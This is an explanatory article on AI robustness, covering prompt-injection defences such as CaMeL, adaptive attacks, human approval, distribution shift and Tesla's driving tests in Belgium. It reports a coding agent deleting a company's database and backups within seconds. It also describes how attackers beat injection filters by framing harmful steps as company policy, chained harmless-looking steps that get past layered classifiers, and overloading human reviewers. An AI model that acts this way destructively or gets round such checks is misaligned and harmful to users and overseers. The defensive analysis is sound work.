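Suppose a user writes, "Find the garage's invoice in my email and pay it." The planning model sees only that sentence. It writes a short program that searches the inbox for the invoice, has a quarantined model read the email and return the amount and account number, and then makes the payment. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and is the only component that can use the email and payment tools.

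Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's other messages. The quarantined model may try to follow it, but the program has no forwarding step and that model cannot add one. The attacker can still supply a false account number, because the program takes the account number from the email.

CaMeL deals with this through labels, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before using a tool, it checks these labels against a policy written in advance. A payment policy might require the account number to come from the user's saved payees. If the number came from an email, the interpreter would stop and ask.

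According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL was much more secure than several simpler defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted prompt injections, and completed only modestly fewer tasks. CaMeL's designers reported that it solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. It can also help when several agents work together, because if one agent passes on the contents of a poisoned database, the agent that receives them also treats them as untrusted.

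An attacker who tries thousands of wordings gains little against the plan itself, because the planning model never reads them. This is an important advantage over defences that depend on a model recognising an attack. This defence still needs an interpreter with no serious bugs and policies that are strict enough.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too (2026)* points out that the design does not suit tasks in which the untrusted data specify the steps. If the user asks an agent to do whatever the plumber's email says, the planner cannot write the program without knowing the email's contents. False information can also distort a result without changing any step. For example, an agent that compares hotels by their reviews can follow its plan exactly and still recommend a hotel that planted convincing fake reviews.

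Designers also face pressure to make exceptions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) discusses FIDES, a related system with an optional exception for values that have only a few possibilities, such as yes or no, on the grounds that an attacker can do little with them. FIDES's own evaluation left the exception off, which seems wise because a single yes can be enough to release a payment.

A self-driving car cannot separate instructions from data so neatly, because it is supposed to obey road signs, which are instructions from strangers. But designers can restrict what a sign can change. They might let a sign lower the car's speed but not raise it above the limit on the map, though the car would then sometimes drive slower than necessary where the map is out of date.

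### Teaching the model to resist

Most defences let the model read everything but try to stop it from following the wrong instructions. Some add reminders of the user's request, some train the model on examples of attacks, and some use a separate model to filter incoming text.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to get around a model's restrictions. Most of the original tests had reported success rates near zero for attackers, but they typically used a fixed list of old attacks or automated methods not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attackers, who study a defence and keep adjusting until something works. Their automated attacks repeatedly generated candidate texts, scored them and improved on the best. The researchers also ran an online competition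 with more than 500 participants.

The adaptive search beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Two of them, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, use special markers or repetition to keep the model's attention on what the user wants. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as rarely as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, which relies on training, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive search. The search also beat three of the four filters more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

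Many of the successful texts were hard to filter because they did not look like attacks. They presented the harmful step as company policy, or as something the agent had to do before finishing the user's task. Real offices send messages like that every day, so a filter strict enough to catch all the attacks would also block a lot of legitimate email.

Another defence, MELON, runs the task a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction for it probably came from the document. Attackers using the automated search beat MELON 76% of the time without knowing how it worked and 95% of the time when they had its full design, so a defence that depends on secrecy is likely to weaken once people study it.

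On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. This comparison somewhat favours the humans, because it combines the results of hundreds of people but uses only one algorithm.

These numbers don't estimate how often criminals succeed, because the attackers had plenty of computing power and many attempts, and in the filter tests they could see the filter's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against careless or opportunistic attackers. But their results mean that a low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is poor evidence of security.

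### What the newest measurements show

Developers have improved their models since then. According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections, which arrive in the conversation, and 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive through outside content. The indirect figure matters more for an agent that reads email and web pages. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) described a similar gap between direct and indirect attacks in an earlier model.

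A rate of 97.13% means about one attack in 35 succeeds. If an attacker sent an email to a thousand inboxes and each agent had that chance of obeying, about 29 would obey. In practice, copies of one model tend to fail together, so depending on the email, almost none of them or nearly all of them might obey.

In Anthropic's September 2026 tests of Claude Fable 5.1, an attack's success depended heavily on the attacker and the setting. The automated attackers that the security company Gray Swan built for the coding and computer-use tests had 200 attempts at each scenario, while the browser test allowed ten.

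| Setting | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once | Same results with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coding, newer and stronger attacker** | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| **Coding, earlier attacker** | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| **Operating a computer through its screen** | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| **Using a web browser** | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

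The extra safeguards in the first three rows are probes, which inspect incoming material for injected instructions before the model acts on it. They cut the stronger coding attacker's successful attempts by more than three-quarters, but kept it out of only two more scenarios. An attacker would usually have failed on a single attempt but would nearly always have succeeded at least once in 200.

Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios used in the evaluation. Real attackers seldom know their target so well, and each failed attempt increases their risk of detection. Fable 5.1 did much better against a fixed collection of 1,804 attacks from public competitions, where the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts was 1.0%, compared with 9.2% for the best model from another developer.

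The coding results also showed that a safeguard against misuse can conflict with protection against takeover. To prevent people from using Fable 5.1 for hacking, Anthropic uses a classifier that diverts suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to the older model, and every successful attack came from its responses. None of the 2,826 requests handled by Fable 5.1 led to a successful attack. However, Fable 5.1 might have done worse on the diverted requests, because the classifier did not pick them at random.

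In the browser test, the safeguard was Auto Mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both layers independently. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an outside firm had run 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attacks. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried to break Auto Mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and his targeted attack succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time, on a small sample.

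Rehberger did not tell the model to do anything harmful. The attack set up the model's surroundings so that a series of reasonable-looking steps ended with the attacker's code running on the computer. Two layers of defence that look for suspicious instructions and dangerous commands can both miss an attack that contains neither in a recognisable form. The layers are then not independent, because the same attack gets past both, just as one power failure stops two steering computers that share a supply.

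Other developers' models have similar weaknesses. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, contains successful attacks on models from every leading provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from alarming results, but even one working attack shows that a model is vulnerable.

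### Asking a person first

In his essay for IEEE Spectrum, Danks recommends keeping people involved because the tricks that fool image classifiers rarely fool humans. A person who sees a stop sign with tape on it still stops. This is a good argument for a driver who is looking at the road, but it is weaker if the person sees only the system's conclusions. Danks gives the example of military intelligence, where software sifts more sensor data than people could check, and commanders may receive a distorted picture with no sign of tampering.

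Asking a person to confirm an agent's actions has the same weakness. If a hijacked agent writes the request for approval, it can describe a transfer to the attacker as a "garage invoice". The payment system should therefore display the recipient and amount itself, preferably on a separate device. The request must also come before the action. Wang and colleagues mention a coding agent that deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for a supervisor to notice and intervene.

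Approval requests work better when they are reserved for actions that could cause harm or are hard to undo, since people who approve dozens of harmless requests soon stop reading them. CaMeL's labels could help identify which actions need approval. For example, a payment to a saved account could go through automatically, while a payment to an account number from a stranger's email would need the user's approval.

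### Attacks on the helper's time

If a system calls for human help when it is in difficulty, attackers can force a handover by causing the difficulty. They can do this by jamming a wireless link or dazzling a camera, without breaking into the computer. In 2023, activists in San Francisco used traffic cones to immobilise driverless cars, which stayed put until someone removed the cones. Jamming is a particular problem for robotaxis because it can both create the need for remote assistance and cut that assistance off.

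An attacker might force a handover just to block a street, or as preparation for something else. They could force it when a driver is least ready to take the wheel, or use it to keep the operators busy with one vehicle while interfering with another.

*DDoD* (Tag, van Berkel and colleagues, 2023) describes a slower version based on sponge attacks, in which an attacker sends inputs that look legitimate but take an unusual amount of computing. Researchers had used one to raise the response time of Microsoft's online translator from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds without sending more requests. The paper suggests that attackers could exhaust people in a similar way, by altering inputs just enough to make the AI system unsure of its answer, so that it passes them to a person.

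For example, a sticker on a car might make a traffic camera's reading of the number plate uncertain, so that an officer has to check the image. One such car is a nuisance, but many could keep officers from other work. Tag and colleagues also discuss medical scans and passport gates. They argue from scenarios and ran no experiment, so it is unclear how easily an attacker could do this in practice.

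An attacker would not need to add many cases to overload a human reviewer. Suppose the reviewer needs two minutes for each doubtful image and the system normally refers 20 an hour, which takes 40 minutes. If an attacker adds 15 an hour, the reviewer has 70 minutes of work every hour, and the backlog grows by five images an hour. The system may be processing thousands of images in that time, so the extra referrals would hardly affect its overall statistics.

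The reviewer's judgement is also likely to suffer. Tag and colleagues cite evidence that performance on tasks requiring sustained attention declines significantly over 30 to 60 minutes. An attacker could therefore begin with harmless but confusing cases and send the one that matters once the reviewer is tired and behind schedule.

Raising the threshold for asking for help would reduce the number of requests, but the system would also decide more doubtful cases alone, including some that an attacker designed to mislead it. A better defence is to limit how much of the helper's time any one source can use. The traffic camera's software could group doubtful images by vehicle, so that a car with a sticker needs one review instead of fifty.

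## Why does a system that works in one setting fail in another?

A traffic camera can misread a number plate that nobody has tampered with because its training data included few plates like it. Such failures result from how developers train and test these systems.

### What a test score measures

Developers train a model on examples, each of which pairs an input x, such as an image, with the right answer y, such as "pedestrian". Statisticians treat the examples as draws from a probability distribution P(x, y), which gives the frequency of each pairing. Training adjusts the model, h, to make its average error on these examples small. In symbols, the aim is a low value of

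R_P(h) = Σ P(x, y) · ℓ(h(x), y)

where ℓ is the penalty for answering h(x) when the right answer is y, for instance 0 if the two match and 1 if they don't. The sum weights each mistake by how often that case occurs under P. A mistake on a case that never occurs under P adds nothing to the sum, so training does nothing to correct it.

Developers then test the model on examples they held back. If those also come from P, the test score is a good estimate of R_P(h). In use, though, the examples may come from a different distribution, Q(x, y). The model's error is then R_Q(h), the same sum with Q in place of P, and a good test score on P does not guarantee that this error will be low.

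*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) belongs to a line of theoretical work that bounds the error on Q by the error on P plus some measure of the shift. In the simplest such bound, that measure is the largest difference between any event's probability under P and its probability under Q. If the difference is 8 percentage points, an error rate of 1% on P can rise to at most 9% on Q. But a developer who has never collected data in the new setting cannot measure the difference, and so cannot use the bound.

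### Three kinds of shift

The distribution P(x, y) is the product of P(x), how common each input is, and P(y | x), how likely each answer is given that input. It is also the product of P(y), how common each answer is, and P(x | y), how likely each input is given that answer. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines three kinds of distribution shift by which of these factors changes and which stays fixed.

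In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not, so Q(x) ≠ P(x) while Q(y | x) = P(y | x). For example, a camera system trained on summer images may be used in winter, when people wear hooded coats but should still be labeled as pedestrians.

In concept shift, the inputs follow the same distribution as before, Q(x) = P(x), but the right answer for the same input has changed, Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x). For example, a company lowers its limit for automatically approving expense claims from €500 to €300, so a €400 claim that its software used to approve now has to go to a manager.

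In label shift, also called prior probability shift, the outcomes change in frequency (Q(y) ≠ P(y)), but the inputs for each outcome have the same distribution as before (Q(x | y) = P(x | y)). For example, more patients have flu during an epidemic, but flu causes the same symptoms.

Label shift, a change in how common each answer is, can make a system much less useful even if the system itself stays the same. Suppose a program flags 90% of chest X-rays that show pneumonia and 10% of those that don't. On a ward where 34% of patients have pneumonia, about 82% of the flagged X-rays show it. In a clinic where 1% of patients have it, only about 8% do. A developer who knows the new frequencies can correct for the shift by multiplying the model's probability for each answer by Q(y)/P(y), the answer's new frequency divided by its old one, and then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

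Covariate shift can't be fixed as simply if the training data contained nothing like the new inputs. Concept shift is hard even to notice because the inputs look the same as before, so somebody has to check the answers to detect it.

Real changes often combine several types of shift. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) describes a combination in which outcome frequencies change differently from group to group, as when flu spreads among children but not adults. When a self-driving car crosses a language border, the words on signs change, which is covariate shift, and the traffic rules may change too, which is concept shift.

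### How a few unfamiliar cases can dominate the errors

Suppose a system gets 1% of familiar cases wrong and 40% of unfamiliar ones. Its developers test it only on familiar cases and measure an error rate of 1%. The company then moves it to a new city, where 8% of cases are unfamiliar. The overall error rate becomes

0.92 × 1% + 0.08 × 40% = 0.92% + 3.2% ≈ 4.1%

Errors have quadrupled, although the system is as accurate on each type of case as before. About 78% of the errors now come from the 8% of cases that are unfamiliar.

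More work on the familiar cases would not help much. Halving their error rate would lower the total from 4.1% to 3.7%, whereas halving it on unfamiliar cases would lower the total to 2.5%.

A smaller shift could go unnoticed. If only 1% of cases were unfamiliar, the overall error rate would be about 1.4%, which a supervisor might put down to chance. Yet that 1% of cases would produce more than a quarter of the errors.

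### The X-rays that gave away their hospital

Shortcut learning can also make a model fail on cases that look familiar to a person. The model relies on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data but has no necessary connection to it.

In 2018, John Zech and colleagues published a study of neural networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. They trained one network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. A network that could identify an image's source could therefore predict the diagnosis quite well without using any information from the lungs.

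The researchers scored the network by how often it ranked a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network scored 0.93 on held-back images from the same two hospitals, but only about 0.82 on images from a third source, Indiana University's hospitals.

This drop led Zech and colleagues to ask what the network had been using. They trained a similar network to name the hospital instead of the disease, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. Maps showed that the image regions with the most influence on this second network included the corners where technicians place metal markers to show left and right. The researchers also calculated that a program that ignored the image and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would score 0.86, which is higher than the original network scored in Indiana.

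The researchers could not determine how much of the network's performance came from the shortcut, and the Indiana patients may have differed in other ways too. But a test on images from the original two hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the shortcut worked as well on the test images as on the training images.

### The same question in another language

The pneumonia network learned from a narrow set of images. Today's large language models train on text from much of the internet, so far fewer cases should be unfamiliar to them. A good way to check this is to ask a model the same question in different languages and compare the answers.

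The best models now lose only a little accuracy on exam-style questions when they work in a language with less digital text. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions in nine languages, with two medical experts reviewing every translation. Five proprietary models scored between 1.9 and 5.5 percentage points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in six languages with more digital text, such as English and Japanese. Other models lost much more. Two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen2.5-72B, both had an overall accuracy of about 65%, but Gemma lost 9.7 points in the three lower-resource languages and Qwen lost 26.8. Three models with specialised medical training lost between 13.6 and 20.8 points, so this training did not make up for weakness in the language.

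Averages over several languages also hide large differences between them. The 14 models scored about 6 points lower in Thai than in English, roughly the same drop as in Chinese, but 15 points lower in Swahili and 29 points lower in Zulu.

Replacing the machine translations with the experts' revised versions changed scores in the three lower-resource languages by about 4 to 6 points on average, sometimes up and sometimes down. That is as large as the whole gap for the best models, so a small gap on a machine-translated test may come from the translation.

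Switching from English to another language lowers models' scores more when they have to act as well as answer. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) translated tasks in which an agent uses simulated phone apps such as email and a calendar. An agent passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts. Across ten languages, seven agents scored between 8.8 and 18.4 points lower than in English. The researchers attributed 55% of the gap to the agents, 35% to faulty translation and 10% to errors by the automatic grader.

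In languages other than English, the agents looked things up more often and made fewer changes, but some of their worst mistakes came from doing too much. Requests in Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian often lack the articles and plural endings that show in English whether the user means one item or several. An agent asked to delete a calendar entry could, for example, delete every matching entry, whereas a human assistant would probably ask which one to delete.

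The evidence on whether bigger models fix this is mixed. Caciolai and colleagues found that larger models within one family did not close the gap. But *M-GATE* (2026), which compared models by release date, found that average translation scores in low-resource languages had risen from 0.33 to 0.51, with the best recent models at about 0.74. Scores in high-resource languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because they had little room to improve. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asia, Gemini 3.7 Flash summarised text almost as well in low-resource languages as in English, while many open models did much worse in the low-resource languages. So newer models may be closing the gap as much through better training data as through size.

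### Robots in homes they have never seen

Robots that follow spoken or written instructions can also fail when the language changes. *Beyond English* (2026) tested robot models on the same instructions in several languages and found that some performed almost as badly with non-English instructions as with no instruction at all. Those models were built on vision-language models that had little multilingual training.

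Robots also have to cope with different rooms, furniture and objects. In April 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested how much varied training data improved its model π0.5. It trained one version on all the data and another without the data from stationary robots in many other homes. Leaving out that data did more harm under unfamiliar conditions. According to the company, the rate at which the robot followed instructions fell from 94% to 33% under those conditions, compared with a fall from 86% to 66% under familiar ones.

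In a larger test in September 2026, the company Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its humanoid robots tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. The robots had practised these chores elsewhere but had never been in the homes. According to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task, and one safety intervention by a person counted as failure.

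Figure's Helix 2.5 model completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 凤凰网's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). A version without pretraining on Figure's large collection of human behaviour completed 9%. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) points out that the company kept the other training conditions the same, so the improvement came from the broader data. Still, a robot that fails at almost half its chores needs somebody nearby. Figure's competitor 1X plans for this by letting owners of its NEO robot book a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar tasks.

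A person can coach a robot through an unfamiliar task, and that coaching can also be used to train the robot to do the task alone. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot that had to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task the company had never demonstrated to it. On its own, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. After several coaching sessions, the company used the instructions to train the part of the system that plans each step, and the robot could then do the task without a coach.

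Physical skills seem to depend more on direct experience than planning does. *OpenRUA* (2026) reports that one robot model succeeded in 0.2% of attempts at 16 unfamiliar tasks that combined several steps, and in 42.1% after training on demonstrations of those tasks. Other researchers added a planning agent with a memory to an existing robot model, which raised its scores but left a large gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. OpenRUA has a general-purpose agent operate the robot, without any model trained on robot demonstrations. It scored 26.3% on the tasks that such models usually train on and 28.1% on the unfamiliar ones. Because it had no training advantage on the first group, it did no worse on the second, but it failed nearly three-quarters of the time on both.

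### Right once and right every time

A model that can do a task may not do it reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill.

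The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then asked how often a model would get a whole family right, with four tries at each of the four questions. The same five models averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind it on single tries but 29.4 points behind on whole families.

Some drop is inevitable when a model has to be right 16 times in a row. If errors were random, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on every try, and about half from questions it sometimes got right.

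In most of the families of four related questions where a leading model made errors, the errors were all on one question, and the model answered the other three perfectly. Different companies' models also tended to make errors on the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and the researchers' quality check had not revealed a reason. Using a second company's model as a backup would therefore offer limited protection.

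In about 8% of wrong answers, the model either solved the well-known version of a puzzle, missing the changed detail, or accepted a false premise. This resembles the pneumonia network's shortcut, since the model answered based on familiar surface features. Another 73% were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Extra reasoning time did little to reduce perception errors. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's whole-family score from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision tasks.

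People and models also did badly on different tasks. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and were very good at counting objects and reading text in images, where the models were weakest. A supervisor who predicts a model's errors from how hard a task would be for a person will therefore often be wrong.

These results do not measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Individual human testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, with one try and no tools.

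### Will more data solve the problem?

In the worked example, the damage depended on the share of cases that were unfamiliar (8%) and the error rate on those cases (40%). Optimists argue that scale and broad training data reduce both. A model trained on more varied data encounters fewer unfamiliar cases, and a model with many skills can combine them to handle those that remain, as the robot with the air fryer partly did.

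Recent progress supports this. Broad pretraining raised Figure's success rate in unseen homes sixfold. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a robot model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world data, beat the previous best average on the RoboCasa365 benchmark by 10.8 points, with its largest gain on combinations of tasks absent from its training. In the summer of 2026, Kelly and colleagues picked questions to defeat leading models, but most of these questions were easy for that autumn's models. Claude Fable 5.1 got every question right in 49.7% of the question families, and its successor, Fable 5.2, did so in 73.7%.

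The pessimistic argument is that rare situations never run out. The engineer Mary Cummings made it in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), when models were much weaker. Engineers who meet a new problem, such as a branch hiding part of a road sign, tend to ask for more examples of it. Cummings called this "finger-in-the-dyke engineering" and doubted that it was practical, since every new sensor and every new condition requires more data. She gave the example of a reversing lorry that hit a driverless shuttle. The lorry driver expected the shuttle to back up, as a human driver would have done, but it had no rule for that situation and could not reverse.

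Models can now infer much of what they cannot see from what they can, so Cummings's further claim that machine learning fundamentally lacks the ability to reason from context now looks weak. But this does not change how often new kinds of events occur. A rule that goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next event will be of a new kind as the share of past events that are still the only one of their kind. If a fleet has logged 100,000 unusual events and 5,000 of them are still the only one of their kind, about one in 20 of the next unusual events will be of a new kind.

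More driving lowers the chance that the next odd event is of a new kind, but often slowly. Suppose the second most common kind of odd event is a quarter as frequent as the most common, the third a ninth as frequent, and so on. Four times as much driving would then only halve that chance, and the fleet would have met about twice as many kinds of event in total. Nobody knows the true pattern for roads or homes, but any pattern with a long tail of rare events has a similar effect.

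Both arguments can be right, because the first is mainly about how well a system handles new cases and the second is about how many new cases it will encounter. The remaining losses are small for the best language models answering questions in a common language, but still large for robots in unfamiliar homes. Data for robots is also harder to collect, because someone or something has to perform the movements.

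Past data, however much there is, can't fully prepare a system for concept shift. If the company with the €300 approval limit lowers it again next month, to below €250, no existing example will reflect the new rule. The software will keep approving €250 claims until somebody gives it the new limit.

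## What happens when a self-driving car crosses a language border or meets unfamiliar roads?

Belgium's rural speed limits vary in the same way as that company's expense rule. In 2017, Dutch-speaking Flanders in the north lowered its default limit on ordinary rural roads from 90 to 70 km/h, while French-speaking Wallonia kept 90. On a country road with no speed sign in view, the limit depends on which side of the language border the car is on, and the road can look identical on both sides. Signs at the border can announce the change, but a car that joins the road a kilometre later doesn't pass them.

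### What changes at the border

Most Belgian signs do not depend on language. A red ring around the number 50, for example, means the same in Dutch-speaking Ghent as in French-speaking Namur. *Code van de openbare weg* (2024), code-de-la-route.be's overview of the signs in the new Belgian highway code, has one picture and one code for each sign, with captions in Dutch and French.

The words that change are mostly place names and the text on the small plates under signs. Place names matter little to software that navigates by satellite position, since the route to Mons is the same whether the signs read "Mons" or "Bergen". They matter more to a driver checking that the car has taken the right exit. The plates matter to the software because they can add an exception or a condition. For example, warning sign A51 shows only that there is a danger, which is named on the plate below.

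A plate in an unfamiliar language is an example of covariate shift, where the input is new but the right answer is the same. Developers can add French plates to the training data or use a model that already reads French. This should be one of the easier problems to fix, because both languages have plenty of digital text.

The rural default limit is a case of concept shift, and more images alone will not fix it. Suppose 60% of the training images of unsigned rural roads come from Flanders and 40% from Wallonia. If the images contain no clue to the region, a model that uses only them is most accurate when it always answers 70. It is then wrong on every Walloon road, and adding more images in the same proportions would not change that.

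A model might learn from real images that nearby French words indicate a speed limit of 90 km/h. This would often work, but it could fail in six municipalities on the edge of Brussels that belong to Flanders and have signs in both French and Dutch.

### Reading the sign, knowing the rule, acting on it

The software has to read a speed sign, work out where its limit applies and control the car accordingly. It can read the sign correctly but misjudge where the limit applies. According to code-de-la-route.be, an ordinary Belgian speed sign applies up to and including the next junction, unless another speed sign or the end of the built-up area comes first. If a car passes a 50 sign on a rural road and then a junction with no new sign, the limit becomes the regional default, which no sign in view shows. In a 30 zone, however, the limit holds through every junction until a sign marks the end of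 the zone.

A car can also get the first two steps right and the third wrong. It may have the correct speed limit stored but exceed it because the driver has set a margin above it, or it may recognise a closed lane but enter it to avoid something else.

Satellite positioning helps mainly with the second step. In the earlier notation for distribution shift, P(y | x) differs between the regions because the law depends on something missing from the image x. If developers add the region r to the input, a single rule P(y | x, r) covers the whole country, giving 70 for an unsigned rural road in Flanders and 90 for one in Wallonia. This removes the concept shift and requires only a short table of regional defaults.

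Tesla's driving software switches itself off when a car enters a country that has not authorised it, according to Belga News Agency's *Belgium approves Tesla self-driving technology for public roads*.

A map helps less with anything that has changed since its last update. When Flanders lowered its default speed limit, a map that stored a separate limit for each road needed thousands of corrections. Roadworks can appear overnight. School-hour limits require a clock and a calendar as well as a map, and no map shows a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Satellite positions can also be off by a few metres, enough to place a car on a motorway when it is really on the adjacent service road.

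The speed limits from the map and the camera will therefore sometimes differ. The camera may read a sign meant for the exit lane, and the map may be out of date, so software that always relies on one of them may drive at the wrong speed. Choosing the lower limit is usually safer in a town, but braking to 50 on a motorway because of a misread sign could cause a crash.

### From Dutch approval to Belgian approval

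The Dutch authority RDW tested Tesla's supervised driving system for more than a year and a half before approving it on 10 April 2026. RDW used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which covers technology that does not fit the existing rules. According to Notebookcheck's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the system does not fully comply with the UN regulation on driver assistance, so the European Commission has to examine whether it is equally safe.

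RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the software. By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had covered about 24 million kilometres with it "without any relevant incidents". That record is reassuring about serious crashes in the Netherlands, but it is little evidence that the cars obey speed limits, because a car doing 44 in a 30 zone would not normally cause an incident that anyone reports.

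Tesla's own safety case, *Article 39*, includes tests on fixed routes in six large European cities. Its fleet-wide studies break down collision rates by road type, quarter, and whether the software or a person was driving, but not by country, so the averages could hide a local weakness.

Annick De Ridder, the Flemish mobility minister, approved the system in June, and her decision automatically applied to all of Belgium, including Wallonia. She said that RDW had shared all its test data and that a shortened test was enough to assess how Belgian roads and traffic rules differ from Dutch ones. The test had begun only the month before. It covered 5,000 kilometres, according to Alvarez (2026) in *Tesla completes Belgium's 5,000-km FSD Supervised local road tests*.

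If a car drives n kilometres without a certain kind of failure, the true rate of that failure could still be as high as about 3/n per kilometre, with 95% confidence. A failure at that rate has about a 5% chance of never occurring over that distance. Even with no such failures, the 5,000-kilometre test therefore cannot rule out one every 1,700 kilometres or so. If the testers drove a fifth of the distance in Wallonia, the test could not rule out a failure every 330 kilometres there.

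A short test is still a reasonable way to find common problems. Much of driving, such as braking for a pedestrian, is the same in both countries, and a fault that occurs in most 30 zones should show up on the first day. OECD's *Tesla FSD Approved in Flanders Despite Safety Warnings and Incident*, an AI-generated summary of press reports, describes internal safety warnings before De Ridder's decision and says the system struggled in Belgian traffic. If that is right, the test was long enough to reveal problems, and the minister approved the system on the understanding that drivers would correct them.

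### Four hundred kilometres in Belgium

In July 2026, Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, tested Tesla's supervised self-driving system over three days and about 400 kilometres. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), the car exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h road segments the group tested around Brussels, averaging 44 km/h. It also often drove too fast in 20 km/h zones.

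With a one-second reaction time and hard braking, a car travelling at 30 km/h stops in about 13 metres, while one travelling at 44 km/h would still be moving at more than 40 km/h after the same distance.

The most informative result was on the screen, which showed that the software had recognised the 30 signs but often gave the speed limit as 50. The camera had read the signs correctly, and the software made the error when working out which limit applied.

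The software may have used an old limit of 50 from the map instead of the camera's reading. Or it may have treated the sign at the start of a 30 zone as an ordinary speed limit sign, dropped the limit at the first junction and returned to the usual 50 for built-up areas. The 50% speed margin that Tesla then allowed could explain the average of 44, but not the 50 on the screen. Tesla later cut the margin to 10%, but this would not correct a wrong limit, so a car using a limit of 50 could still drive at 55.

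Johanna.be also filmed the car trying to overtake cyclists on Belgian cycle streets, where the law requires motorists to stay behind them. The Netherlands has streets with the same name, but they have long had no special status in Dutch traffic law. If the software learned from Dutch cycle streets, it could have learned behaviour that was legal there but illegal in Belgium. This explanation is a guess, but if it is right, the failure was concept shift without a change of language.

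The group also praised the car, which it found cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists and often ready to give way.

The test shows that the system had trouble with local rules, but not that language caused the trouble. Speed limit signs show a number in a red ring, with no Dutch or French text, and the clearest error came after the software had read that number correctly. Three days of testing with one campaign group's car is also too little to estimate how often the error happens across Belgium.

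Belgium would be a good place to test the effect of language separately, because its borders combine the two changes in different ways:

| Crossing | Main language on signs | Default rural limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Netherlands to Flanders** | Dutch on both sides | 80 to 70 km/h |
| **Flanders to French-speaking Wallonia** | Dutch to French | 70 to 90 km/h |
| **French-speaking Wallonia to the German-speaking east** | French to German | 90 km/h on both sides |

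The rules would be the more likely cause if errors rose mainly at the first crossing, and language would be more likely if they rose mainly at the third. The testers would need to choose similar roads on both sides of each crossing and drive them many times with the same software version and settings. Road layout and local driving habits could still differ, so the result would be good evidence but not proof.

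### The replies, and the vote in December

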